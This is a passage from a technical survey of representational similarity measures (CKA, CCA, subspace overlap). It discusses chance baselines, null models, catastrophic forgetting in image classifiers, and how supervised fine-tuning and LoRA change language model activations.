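Besides CKA and Procrustes, they tested measures based on neighbours. Mutual k-nearest neighbours finds each input's k closest inputs in both models and computes the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. For n inputs, the value expected by chance is k/(n − 1) regardless of the models' width, or about 1% when k = 10 and n is about 1,000.

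| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| CKA with a distance-based (RBF) kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a much weaker one, and its size depends on the choice of models. For the RV coefficient, which has the same formula as linear CKA, calibration reduced the correlation from 0.92 to 0.31 on a smaller set of 48 pairings, which also supplied the Procrustes figures. Calibration entirely removed the trend for unbiased CKA, which leaves out each input's dot product with itself, the main source of the width effect. The raw correlation of 0.65 for unbiased CKA presumably came mostly from searching more layers.

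Vision and language models still show some similarity after calibration, since all 204 pairings beat the shuffled baseline at the 5% level, both for CKA and for neighbours. But the calibrated results no longer support the claim that the models' overall geometry becomes more alike with scale. An RBF kernel narrow enough to depend on the exact distances between close inputs gave raw scores near 1 and calibrated scores near 0. The models therefore have similar sets of neighbouring inputs, but the distances between those inputs differ.

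Similarity above a shuffled baseline shows only that some relationship exists. Two networks can exceed the baseline because both respond to something as simple as brightness. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* adds a second control, a randomly initialized network that receives the same images, which shows how much similarity comes from the inputs without any training.

### Column subspaces that must intersect

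Chance inflates canonical correlations for a different reason. Two subspaces with dimensions a and b in Rⁿ share at least a + b − n dimensions, because together they span a + b dimensions minus those they share, and this total can't exceed n.

Suppose two unrelated layers have 600 neurons each and are compared on 1,000 inputs. Their column subspaces share at least 600 + 600 − 1,000 = 200 dimensions, so at least 200 canonical correlations equal 1. Centring confines both subspaces to 999 dimensions, which raises the minimum to 201. The k/d baseline gives an expected overlap of 600/999, or about 0.6. The other 399 squared correlations average about 0.4, so the layers look substantially similar even outside the dimensions they must share. With 10,000 inputs, the subspaces need not intersect, and the expected overlap falls to 0.06.

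*Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) points out that the forced correlations carry no information about the true ones, and recommends first reducing each dataset to its principal components. Keeping 50 directions from each 600-neuron layer lowers the expected overlap to 0.05. The paper also proposes ways to choose the number of components to keep from each dataset together with the number of correlated signals, since keeping too few components can discard the signals.

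Even with enough inputs to avoid a forced intersection, unrelated layers can have canonical correlations well above zero. *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2023) describes Wachter's 1980 result that when the dimensions of two unrelated datasets grow in proportion to the sample size, most of their canonical correlations stay well above zero. For two unrelated 100-neuron layers on 1,000 inputs, the mean squared correlation is only 0.10, but the largest correlation is about 0.6, so a researcher who looked only at the top few would think the layers shared something.

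Real shared directions are also hard to locate. Bykhovskaya and Gorin prove that the estimated canonical variable lies at an angle to the true one, and that this angle doesn't shrink to zero as the dataset grows unless the ratio of inputs to neurons also keeps growing.

The extreme case is a layer with at least as many neurons as the dataset has examples. Let X and Y be n × p activation matrices of rank n, which requires p ≥ n. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* shows that any measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives X and Y the same score against any third layer, even if X comes from a trained network and Y from a random number generator. This holds because X and Y can each be extended with p − n rows to form invertible p × p matrices X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y,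 so Y is an invertible linear transformation of X.

The theorem doesn't apply to CKA, because remixing can change its value. Remixing can also change projection-weighted CCA, but this measure is a weighted average of the correlations, so it still equals 1 when they all do. In simulations with unrelated layers, Gröger and colleagues found that projection-weighted CCA approached its maximum once the width reached the number of inputs. SVCCA barely changed with width, because they fixed the number of directions it kept. The mean canonical correlation peaked when the width was about equal to the number of inputs, then declined. It probably declined because the divisor grows with the number of neurons, while at most n − 1 correlations can be nonzero.

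### Scores from a limited number of neurons

Neuroscientists who compare a network with a brain can record only a small sample of the brain's neurons. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) show in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* that such sampling makes CKA and truncated CCA too low. If a population's variance is spread over effectively 20 directions, the CKA between the whole population and a random sample of 20 of its neurons is only about 0.70. With 200 neurons it is about 0.95.

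The estimated response patterns are the eigenvectors of the matrix of dot products between inputs. Sampling neurons perturbs this matrix, which causes errors in the estimates by mixing patterns with similar variances. In the simplest model, one pattern has a large variance and all the others have variance 1. If the large variance exceeds a threshold set by the ratio of inputs to neurons, the leading estimated pattern lies at a moderate angle to the true one. Below the threshold, the estimate spreads over all the other patterns and has almost no overlap with the true one. Similarly, when the variances decay gradually, only the first few patterns can be estimated reliably.

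Sampling can reverse the ranking of two models. Kang and colleagues simulated one model that shared a brain's three strongest patterns and another that matched the next three more closely. The second had the higher true CCA score, but with 30 sampled neurons and 200 inputs the first scored higher, because the second's score depended on patterns that were poorly estimated from the sample.

Their correction assumes that the true variances follow a power law and fits the rate of decay to the observed variances. It then uses random matrix theory to predict how much each estimated pattern overlaps with each true pattern. Finally, it searches for the true overlaps between brain and model, each between 0 and 1, that best reproduce the observed overlaps. It recovers only the leading patterns, but these dominate CKA.

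In simulations with two identical populations, the corrected score was close to 1 with only about 20 neurons. When applied to 20 of 103 neurons recorded from primate visual area V2, the method gave higher scores than the uncorrected comparison. The true scores for the V2 recordings are unknown, and the result depends on the power-law assumption.

The upward bias from wide layers and the downward bias from few neurons are compatible. In both analyses, CKA on a fixed set of inputs tends to rise with the number of neurons, but the bias is measured against different targets. Kang and colleagues want the score that the full population would get on those inputs, so a small sample of neurons scores too low. Gröger and colleagues want unrelated layers to score zero, so a wide layer on few inputs scores too high. When both networks are artificial, all the neurons are available, and the number of inputs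 is usually the limitation.

### Choosing a null for row subspaces

Activations favor some directions in neuron space, but the k/d baseline assumes that subspaces could point anywhere. Suppose ten directions in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream are among the top 50 for nearly any text. Two unrelated sets of prompts then have an overlap of at least 10/50 = 0.20, about 16 times the baseline of 0.012. Exceeding the baseline is therefore weak evidence that two prompt sets have anything specific in common.

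Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, studied this concentration in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. About 5% of its residual channels (single coordinates of the residual stream) had average activations unusually far from zero. Removing such channels raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10 to over a million. Removing the same number of randomly chosen channels raised it to 35.

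The subspaces for correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems overlapped almost completely within the high-activation channels, and less in the remaining channels. Part of this difference may be due to chance, because the high-activation group contains only about 77 of the model's 1,536 channels. Two random 50-dimensional subspaces would have an expected overlap of 0.65 in that group, compared with 0.03 in the remaining channels.

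A stricter null uses random subspaces drawn from the data's covariance. One way to draw a subspace is to pool the activations from both conditions, draw k random vectors with the pooled covariance, and orthonormalise them. The overlaps between many pairs of subspaces drawn this way show how much overlap to expect by chance. For k = 1, the expected overlap is roughly 1/D instead of 1/d. In a 4,096-dimensional stream with D = 20, that is 0.05 instead of 0.0002.

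This null can also support a claim of separation. An overlap of 0.05 looks high against a uniform baseline of 0.012 but may be well below the overlap expected from the covariance. Elsayed and colleagues used random subspaces of this kind in their monkey study, and *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* also compared its recordings and network model with random subspaces.

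Reordering inputs doesn't change a row subspace, so for a permutation test the researcher can instead pool the inputs from both conditions, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recompute the overlap. If the real conditions overlap less than the groups do in nearly all the random divisions, the network uses different directions for the two conditions. This tests for a difference between the conditions, whereas the covariance-matched null tests whether they are unusually close or unusually far apart.

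Permutation tests also assume that the shuffled units are interchangeable. Tokens from the same text violate this assumption because they share a topic and a style. Treating 100,000 tokens from 1,000 texts as independent makes the random groups too similar, so even a trivial difference between the conditions can look significant. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted permutations for grouped data. When comparing two sets of prompts, this means shuffling whole texts between the groups.

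A split-half comparison gives the other end of the scale, the overlap to expect when nothing has changed. The researcher divides one condition's inputs in two, computes a subspace from each half at the same checkpoint and measures their overlap. This overlap can be far below 1 for the reason Kang and colleagues identify, with inputs now in place of neurons. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons and one direction with five times the variance of every other. The leading direction estimated from 1,024 inputs has a squared cosine of about 0.38 with the true one. Two halves of 1,024 inputs each would therefore overlap by about 0.38², or 0.14, at k = 1.

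An overlap of 0.14 between two checkpoints, measured on separate samples of that size, would then not be evidence of change. If both checkpoints process the same inputs, they share much of the sampling error, and their overlap can exceed the split-half value. A fair ceiling therefore uses the same number of inputs as the main comparison, and uses separate inputs only if the main comparison does.

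## Locating forgetting in image classifiers

A network that learns one task and then trains on another usually gets much worse at the first, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021) used overlaps between row subspaces to find where in an image classifier this happens. They concluded that the layers near the output are mainly responsible, because training on the second task moves the representations of the first task's images into the directions that the second task uses. The overlaps support this description of the movement, but they are weaker evidence that training erased the network's information about the first task, since later experiments recovered much of it from the same layers.

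### Two tasks in sequence

The main experiment splits CIFAR-10 into two tasks. The network first learns to distinguish airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer (task 1), and then dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks (task 2). Training on task 2 uses no images from task 1. Each task has its own output layer, called a head, and the tasks share all the layers below. Training on task 2 does not update the task 1 head, so any loss of accuracy on task 1 comes from changes in the shared layers.

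Another version, based on CIFAR-100, uses the same labels in both tasks but different images. For example, "trees" are maples in task 1 and willows in task 2, and "aquatic mammals" are dolphins and then whales. The network has a single head, which is trained on both tasks.

Ramasesh and colleagues trained three convolutional architectures, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, until they fitted the training images. On CIFAR-10 this typically took 30 epochs per task. Training on task 2 reduced accuracy on task 1, where guessing would give 20%, from 87% to 48% in the DenseNet, from 77% to 59% in the ResNet and from 80% to 59% in the VGG.

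### Three overlaps

To compare two sets of activations from the same layer, Ramasesh and colleagues centred each matrix and took its k leading principal components. With these components as the columns of Vₖ and Uₖ, the score is

(1/k)‖VₖᵀUₖ‖²_F,

which is the subspace overlap. Because it compares row subspaces, the two matrices can come from different images.

They set k to the number of components that hold 80% of the variance in the final layer, and used the same k in every layer. On CIFAR-10 this gave k = 3 for the ResNet and 4 for the VGG and DenseNet. On CIFAR-100 it gave 4 for the ResNet, 7 for the VGG and 5 for the DenseNet. "Before" and "after" in the table mean before and after training on task 2.

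| Activations compared | What differs | Lower layers | Higher layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 before, task 2 after | Images and weights | High | Low |
| Task 1 before, task 1 after | Weights | High | Low |
| Task 2 after, task 1 after | Images | High | High |

The paper does not state which checkpoint supplied the task 2 activations, but its interpretation holds only if they came from the checkpoint after training on task 2. It plots the overlaps but does not list their values. On the plots, the low overlaps fall towards 0.3, while the overlap between the two tasks after training appears to stay above about 0.7 in every layer.

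In the higher layers, then, task 1 images now vary mainly along the directions task 2 images use, rather than along their old ones. Ramasesh and colleagues call this "subspace erasure". It would explain the loss of accuracy, because the task 1 head still applies its old weights. If task 1 images now vary little along the directions those weights are sensitive to, the head's output carries little information about the images.

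The paper also reports linear CKA between the activations for task 1 images before and after training on task 2. In the ResNet, CKA was 0.97 in the first block and 0.22 in the last, so by this measure too, most of the change is in the higher layers. But CKA can't show which directions in neuron space the activations moved to. Suppose task 1 images vary along neurons 1 and 2 before the second stage. Training might move the same response patterns to neurons 3 and 4, which task 2 uses, or to neurons 5 and 6, which it does not. CKA is 1 in both cases because it ignores rotations of neuron space, while the subspace overlap with task 2 is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. CKA also can't compare task 1 activations directly with task 2 activations, because it needs the same images on both sides.

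### Freezing and resetting layers

Overlaps are only correlational evidence about what causes forgetting, so Ramasesh and colleagues also intervened on the layers. In one experiment, they froze the lowest layers after task 1 and trained the rest on task 2. Freezing the lowest few had little effect on task 2 accuracy, which suggests that both tasks can use the same early features. Freezing those layers at their random starting weights would have been a useful control, because it would have shown how much the result depends on what the network learned from task 1.

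In a more direct test of forgetting, the researchers trained the network on task 2, then restored some layers to their weights from the end of task 1. Restoring the highest layers improved task 1 accuracy much more than restoring the same number of the lowest layers. The first version of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) specifies that the restored layers did not include the output head.

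They then kept the lower layers as task 2 had left them, restored the higher layers and retrained those on task 1. Task 1 accuracy returned nearly to its original level even when they retrained only the last couple of stages. The lower layers' features were therefore still usable for task 1.

The higher layers' importance does not come from larger weight changes. On CIFAR-10, the last layers' weights changed no more than the earlier layers' weights during task 2, and changed less by straight-line distance. Small changes in several layers can add up to a large change in the activations near the output.

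These interventions identify the layers that matter, but they don't test whether the overlap between the tasks causes forgetting. For that, the paper uses a simplified model in which only the final weights θ learn during task 2. If g(x) is the vector of features for image x, the output is f(x) = θᵀg(x). A training step of size η on task 2 changes the output for a task 1 image x by

Δf(x) = −η Σ g(x)ᵀg(x′) · ∂L/∂f(x′),

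where the sum runs over the task 2 images x′ and L is the loss. If the features of x are perpendicular to those of every task 2 image, the output for x never changes.

Ramasesh and colleagues tested this in a small network that learned to separate cars from planes (task 1) and then cats from horses (task 2). Forgetting decreased when they rotated the features of the task 2 images away from those of task 1. The final weights still changed substantially, but the changes no longer affected task 1.

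But high overlap is not enough to cause forgetting. The 2020 version gives the example of a second task identical to the first, where the overlap is complete and the network forgets nothing. When the researchers blended images from the two tasks to vary how similar they were, forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity.

### Replay and weight penalties

Ramasesh and colleagues also compared three methods of reducing forgetting. Replay mixes some stored task 1 images into the training for task 2. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for task 1, by adding

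(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

to the loss. Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after task 1, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ estimates the weight's importance from squared gradients. Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses the same kind of penalty but estimates importance from how much each weight's changes reduced the loss during task 1.

All three methods kept the higher layers' responses to task 1 images closer to their original state, as measured by CKA. After training, replay reduced the overlap between the two tasks in the highest layers, while EWC and SI maintained or increased it. Ramasesh and colleagues conclude that replay stores the tasks in orthogonal subspaces and that EWC and SI encourage the network to reuse features. The row comparison was useful here because CKA increased under all three methods.

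Replay moved the two subspaces apart, but "orthogonal" seems too strong. In the plots that vary the amount of replay, overlap in the highest layers appears to stay at about 0.7 or more with replay fractions of 0.1 and 0.15. At k = 3, an overlap of 0.7 could mean that all three principal angles are about 33°, far from the 90° of orthogonal subspaces.

Some separation may also be an ordinary result of training on both tasks together. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, studied the geometry of classifiers trained on a sequence of tasks until they fit the data almost perfectly. With a single head and balanced replay, the average activation vectors of the classes were roughly equally far apart, and every pair had about the same dot product, c. For classes 1 and 2 from one task and 3 and 4 from another,

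(m₁ − m₂)ᵀ(m₃ − m₄) = c − c − c + c = 0.

So the directions that separate the classes of one task are perpendicular to those that separate the classes of the other. This argument doesn't directly apply to the CIFAR-10 experiment, which uses two heads, because Lanzillotta and colleagues found no consistent arrangement between tasks in that setting. A comparison with a network trained on both tasks at once would show how much of the separation is specific to replay.

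### Shared directions without shared features

A high overlap between tasks could mean that the network reuses features, or that a few directions have high variance for almost any image. The second explanation is a serious possibility because k is small. If three directions hold 80% of the variance of the pooled activations in a layer of 128 neurons, the covariance-matched baseline at k = 1 is about 0.2 or more, while the uniform baseline is less than 0.01.

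The overlaps are also harder to interpret in the lower layers, because the researchers chose k from the final layer. In other layers, three or four directions may hold much less than 80% of the variance. Near the input, the strongest directions probably reflect properties such as brightness and broad patches of colour, which vary in any collection of photographs, so even an untrained network might show high overlap. The freezing and retraining experiments are therefore better evidence of reuse in the lower layers than the overlaps.

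For the higher layers, a useful baseline would be the overlap between task 1 and task 2 images before training on task 2. If that overlap was already high, the high overlap afterwards would not be a result of that training. Ramasesh and colleagues report something close to this baseline for pairs of two-class tasks, using a measure they call trace overlap. It is the row-side counterpart of linear CKA, and compares the principal directions in neuron space for the two sets of images, weighted by their strengths. When the first task was airplanes versus automobiles and the second was deer versus dogs, the trace overlap was already about 0.8 or higher throughout the ResNet and DenseNet before the second stage. However, the measure as defined doesn't centre the activations, so much of this overlap could come from the two tasks having a similar average activation.

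*Heads collapse, features stay* tests more directly what the shared directions represent. Lanzillotta and colleagues took the subspace spanned by the centred class averages of the current task and projected the class averages of earlier tasks onto it. Without replay, these projections fell almost to zero soon after the network switched tasks, becoming as small as those for classes the network had never trained on. The remaining differences between old classes lay outside the current task's subspace.

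This result and subspace erasure come from different measurements, which may explain why one study finds task 1 inside task 2's subspace and the other finds it outside. Principal components reflect all the variation between images, including variation within a class, whereas Lanzillotta and colleagues projected only the class averages. Cat images may vary in how much they resemble dogs or horses, even if the average cat and the average airplane have the same projection onto task 2's subspace.

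For example, suppose task 1 images vary along two directions after training on task 2. One has 90% of the variance and coincides with the leading direction of task 2, but cats and airplanes have the same distribution along it. The other has 10% of the variance and separates the two classes perfectly. At k = 1 the overlap between the tasks is 1, yet the shared direction is useless for task 1. High overlap in the higher layers is therefore weak evidence that the tasks share useful features. The same is true of the claim that EWC and SI encourage reuse, although that claim is more plausible because these methods preserve accuracy.

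### How much information survives

The example also shows that a low overlap with the old subspace need not mean that information is lost. After each network had forgotten task 1, Ramasesh and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on activations from throughout the network. Its accuracy was 76% for the ResNet and 79% for the VGG, about one percentage point below the original networks, and 80% for the DenseNet, compared with 87% originally. The same procedure on untrained networks gave 42–54%.

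These classifiers could use the lower layers, and they relied on them more after forgetting. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) tested each block separately. They repeated the two-task CIFAR-10 experiment and trained a linear probe on the task 1 images before and after task 2. The table gives their results for the ResNet, with the CKA values from the original study.

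| Block | Probe accuracy before task 2 | Probe accuracy after task 2 | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.5% | 64.6% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 71.6% | 71.3% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 77.6% | 76.5% | 0.78 |
| 4 | 80.1% | 79.0% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 85.8% | 80.1% | 0.22 |

The network's own accuracy on task 1 fell from about 85% to 64%, but the probe on the last block lost less than 6 points. The probe on block 4 lost only about 1 point, even though CKA was 0.31. Most of the forgetting therefore came from the mismatch between the old head and the changed layers. The higher layers also lost some information, which agrees with Ramasesh and colleagues on where forgetting happens but not on how severe it is.

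Longer sequences of tasks show a similar gap. Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *The Stable Recovery Manifold*, trained a ResNet-18 on ten CIFAR-100 tasks in a row. By the end, the leading subspace for the first task had turned by an average of 65°, and the network's accuracy on that task had fallen from 77% to 9%. With a retrained head, accuracy still averaged about 70% over the checkpoints. The share of variance within the original 100 leading directions fell from 94% to 57%.

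Trivedi and Melwani argue that the rotation angle largely determines how much accuracy a new head can recover, because the angle and the recovered accuracy had a correlation of −0.86. But that correlation comes from ten successive checkpoints, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will be correlated. In their own regression, which also includes probe accuracy and captured variance, the coefficient for the angle is close to zero and has the opposite sign.

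Probe accuracy can overstate what a network remembers. A network trained only on dogs and horses may learn features that separate cats from deer fairly well. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeated an experiment by Hess and colleagues that measured probe accuracy on the fifth task of a CIFAR-100 sequence. Once the network moved on to later tasks, accuracy quickly fell to its level before the fifth task. By this measure, the network lost nearly everything it had gained from training on that task. The right baseline for the table above would be a probe on a network trained only on task 2, rather than on an untrained network.

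### Forgetting feature by feature

A subspace overlap treats everything that a layer represents about a task as a single object. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, instead describe forgetting in terms of individual features, such as a texture or a type of background. They assume that a layer's activation vector is a weighted sum,

a(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)φᵢ,

where fᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is present in the input x, and the feature vector φᵢ is the feature's direction and strength in neuron space. Training can rotate a feature vector or change its length.

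Either change can make a feature harder to read. Masip and colleagues measure this by the feature's allocated capacity,

Cᵢ = (φᵢᵀφᵢ)² / Σⱼ(φᵢᵀφⱼ)²,

which is 1 when the feature's vector is perpendicular to all the others. Capacity can fall because feature vectors rotate towards each other or because one of them shrinks, which the authors call fading. Even if capacity stays the same, later layers may misread a feature that has moved or changed in strength.

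Suppose a layer has two features whose vectors have length 1 and lie 60° apart. Each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If training halves the length of the first vector, that feature's capacity falls to 0.5. The two vectors still span the same plane, so the overlap between the old and new subspaces at k = 2 is 1.

This account also helps explain why tasks that use the same subspace can cause different amounts of forgetting. In a linear toy model, Masip and colleagues show that a feature's vector doesn't change if the feature is never active during the second task, as long as the optimizer doesn't shrink unused weights. When both tasks activated the same features, forgetting depended on how the second task used them. Models lost an average of 36% of their earlier performance when the old features were irrelevant to the new task, 33% when they had the opposite meaning and 21% when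 they had the same meaning.

The 0.21 loss occurred even though CKA remained high and a new probe recovered nearly all the performance. Training had lengthened the feature vectors, so the old readout overestimated the features. Neither CKA nor subspace overlap changes when all the features are scaled by the same factor.

Masip and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 as five two-class tasks, each with its own head. They identified features with a crosscoder, a network that learns one shared list of features for several checkpoints and a separate vector for each feature at each checkpoint. In the last layer, the vectors of each task's five most important features shortened during later tasks, while their directions did not become much more entangled. The researchers then built new heads from the updated vectors. The new heads restored accuracy for the first task but did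 little for the others, so the researchers concluded that this shortening, or fading, was the main cause of forgetting.

That conclusion is tentative. The new heads could also have failed because the crosscoder missed something that the original heads used, and crosscoders trained from different random seeds can find different features. When the tasks shared one head, entanglement appeared to matter more. Masip and colleagues also found that important features gained capacity in earlier layers as training continued. Ramasesh and colleagues had described lower layers as stable, but their overlaps would not change if a feature became stronger within the same subspace.

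## Supervised fine-tuning of language models

Supervised fine-tuning continues a language model's training on prompts paired with the answers it should give. Experiments from 2026 seem to disagree about how much this changes a layer. The leading direction of the activations can stay almost the same while interpretable features computed from the activations change substantially. Separately fine-tuned models can use nearly the same neurons yet have large principal angles between their upper layers. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers compared, how many directions they kept, and whether they subtracted the average activation.

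### Leading directions in Llama-3-8B

*ZO-Act* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model without backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, which needs a lot of memory. Instead, it perturbs the weights at random and estimates the gradient from the change in the loss. The estimates get noisier as the number of perturbed values grows, so the method only changes the weights along a few directions. The paper therefore checks whether row subspaces move.

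Dong and colleagues choose these directions from the layer's inputs. If a layer computes Y = XW, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights W is

G = XᵀG_Y,

where G_Y is the gradient with respect to Y. Every column of G is a weighted sum of the rows of X, so it lies in the row subspace of the inputs. When a few directions dominate X, the gradient tends to concentrate along them too. The method therefore puts the r leading right singular vectors of X into a matrix V, and trains only B in the new weights W + VB. It computes V once, before training begins, which would be a poor choice if the subspace soon moved elsewhere.

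To test this, Dong and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, using ordinary gradients. They trained it for three epochs on RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They then compared the leading row subspaces from before and after training at the inputs to the query projection, one of the weight matrices in an attention layer.

At rank 1, the overlap was close to 1 in all three layers examined, which were the first (0), a middle one (15) and the last (31). At rank 32 it was slightly lower but still high. The paper plots the overlaps without giving values, but the overlap expected by chance between uniformly random subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space is only 0.0002 at rank 1 and 0.008 at rank 32.

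The result for layer 0 is weak evidence of stability, and the other two layers are more informative. The inputs to layer 0 are rescaled token embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token, so changes to the attention and MLP weights can't affect them.

The original subspace also remained relevant to training. Dong and colleagues measured the share of the gradient's squared Frobenius norm that this subspace captured at the final checkpoint, ‖VᵀG‖²_F/‖G‖²_F. One direction captured a noticeable share, and 32 captured more. Their own method's accuracy on RTE was 87.0% at rank 1 and 80.9–84.5% at ranks 32, 128 and 256. A higher rank also makes the gradient estimates noisier, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that the other directions are useless.

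### Why the rank matters

Overlap can decrease as the rank increases from 1 to 32, even if training hardly changes the layer. By the Davis–Kahan theorem (see the first section), a small change in the covariance can rotate the leading subspace substantially if the variances on either side of the rank cutoff are nearly equal.

With C and C′ for the covariance matrices before and after fine-tuning, the bound is

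sin θₖ ≤ ‖C′ − C‖/Δ,

where Δ is the k-th largest eigenvalue of C minus the (k + 1)-th largest of C′, provided that this is positive. The overlap is therefore at least 1 − (‖C′ − C‖/Δ)².

Suppose three neurons are uncorrelated and have variances of 10, 1.01 and 1.00. Fine-tuning changes the variances to 10, 1.00 and 1.01, so ‖C′ − C‖ is only 0.01.

| Rank kept | Gap Δ | Largest angle the bound allows | Actual largest angle | Overlap |
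|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.99 | 0.06° | 0° | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 90° | 90° | 0.5 |
| 3 | None | None | 0° | 1 |

At rank 2, the leading subspace changes from the plane of neurons 1 and 2 to the plane of neurons 1 and 3. The planes share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, so the overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, even though the layer has barely changed. Weighting directions by variance avoids the problem here. The old plane captures 11.00 units of the new variance and the best possible plane captures 11.01, so the alignment index is 0.999.

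A single swap lowers the overlap less at higher ranks. If one of 32 directions leaves the subspace and a perpendicular one replaces it, the overlap is 31/32, or about 0.97. The slightly lower overlap in Llama-3-8B at rank 32 could therefore come from a few swaps near the cut-off, or from many directions each rotating a little. The spectrum would show whether swaps were likely.

### Stable activations, changing features

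Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared activations token by token rather than subspaces. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, each on a different task: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling had 50.

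For each token in a set of held-out texts, Chopra computed the cosine similarity between the residual-stream activations before and after training. Chopra then passed both activations through a sparse autoencoder and computed the cosine similarity between the outputs of its first stage.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation vector h by combining a few directions from a long list:

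h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

The directions dᵢ and the constant vector b are the same for every input. The first stage, the encoder, computes each feature activation zᵢ by subtracting b from h, taking a weighted sum of the result, and setting zᵢ to zero if the sum falls below a learned threshold. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalizes using many features at once. The resulting features are often easier to interpret than single neurons. For example, one might respond mainly to computer code.

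Chopra used published autoencoders that Google had trained on the original model, and did not retrain them. The largest had 262,144 features for a residual stream with 1,152 dimensions. The table gives the average cosines at the end of training.

| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
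| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a substantial change in meaning. But a cosine of 0.960 is a larger change than it sounds. It corresponds to an angle of 16°, and if the activation keeps its length, the change is 28% of that length. (The study's introduction gives the lowest feature cosine as 0.509, not 0.557.)

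The average activation can also keep the raw cosine high. Suppose it accounts for 90% of the squared length of every activation and does not change. Even if fine-tuning replaced everything else with unrelated values, the cosine would still be about 0.90. Subtracting b may remove much of this shared part before the autoencoder computes its features.

The thresholds can exaggerate small changes. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and a threshold of 1. The encoder's sums for a token are 1.05 and 0.95 before training, and 0.95 and 1.05 afterwards. The cosine between the two pairs of sums is 0.995, but the feature activations go from (1.05, 0) to (0, 1.05), so their cosine is 0.

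A useful control would add random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change to the original activations, then measure the feature cosine again. If the cosine fell nearly as far, the drop would mostly reflect the autoencoder's sensitivity to any change of that size. Without this control, the results establish that the features changed but not that fine-tuning affected them specifically.

None of these cosines measures whether the row subspace moved. If every centred activation changed sign, the cosine between old and new centred activations would be −1, but the subspace would be the same. A weak direction could also disappear entirely while the cosine was still 0.996.

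### Decomposing the change

Chopra also examined the directions in which fine-tuning moved the activations. Let X₀ and X₁ contain the activations for the same tokens before and after training. The drift matrix is

D = X₁ − X₀,

with one row for each token. Chopra centred D and computed its singular value decomposition. The leading right singular vector is the direction along which the change varied most from token to token.

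This direction accounted for 68–89% of the variance of the change in layer 7, depending on the task, but only 17–33% in layer 22. Fine-tuning therefore changed layer 7 mostly along one direction and layer 22 along many.

These are shares of the change, not of the layer's activations. If an activation's length stays the same, the typical cosine of 0.996 in layer 7 implies a change about 9% as long as the activation, or less than 1% of its squared length. A concentrated change of this size may have little effect on the leading subspace. It has none if the drift direction lies inside the subspace and the change does not alter which directions rank high enough to be included. Projecting the drift directions onto the original leading subspace would test whether they lie inside it, but Chopra compared them with the autoencoder's features.

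Chopra shifted the original activations by one standard deviation along each drift direction and counted how often each feature switched on or off. For each direction that caused unusually many switches, Chopra had a language model sort the descriptions of the ten features that switched most often into seven categories. In layer 22, features related to code formed the largest category for both MultiNLI and GSM8K, although neither task involves programming. The counts are small: 4 of 10 features for MultiNLI and 5 of 20 for GSM8K.

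Chopra also concludes that safety training mainly disrupts early layers, because the analysis of WildJailbreak found 30 switched features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. These counts result from the method, which selected three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22, and took ten features for each. The cosines suggest the opposite, since safety training, like the other tasks, changed both the activations and the features more in layer 22 than in layer 7.

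### LoRA adapters and the chance baseline

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and leaves the original weights unchanged. It adds the product BA of two much smaller matrices to a weight matrix. The shared inner dimension r of B and A is the adapter's rank, which is separate from the rank kept in a subspace comparison. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained adapters with ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32 for Gemma-2-9B, using 10,000 examples of instructions and answers.

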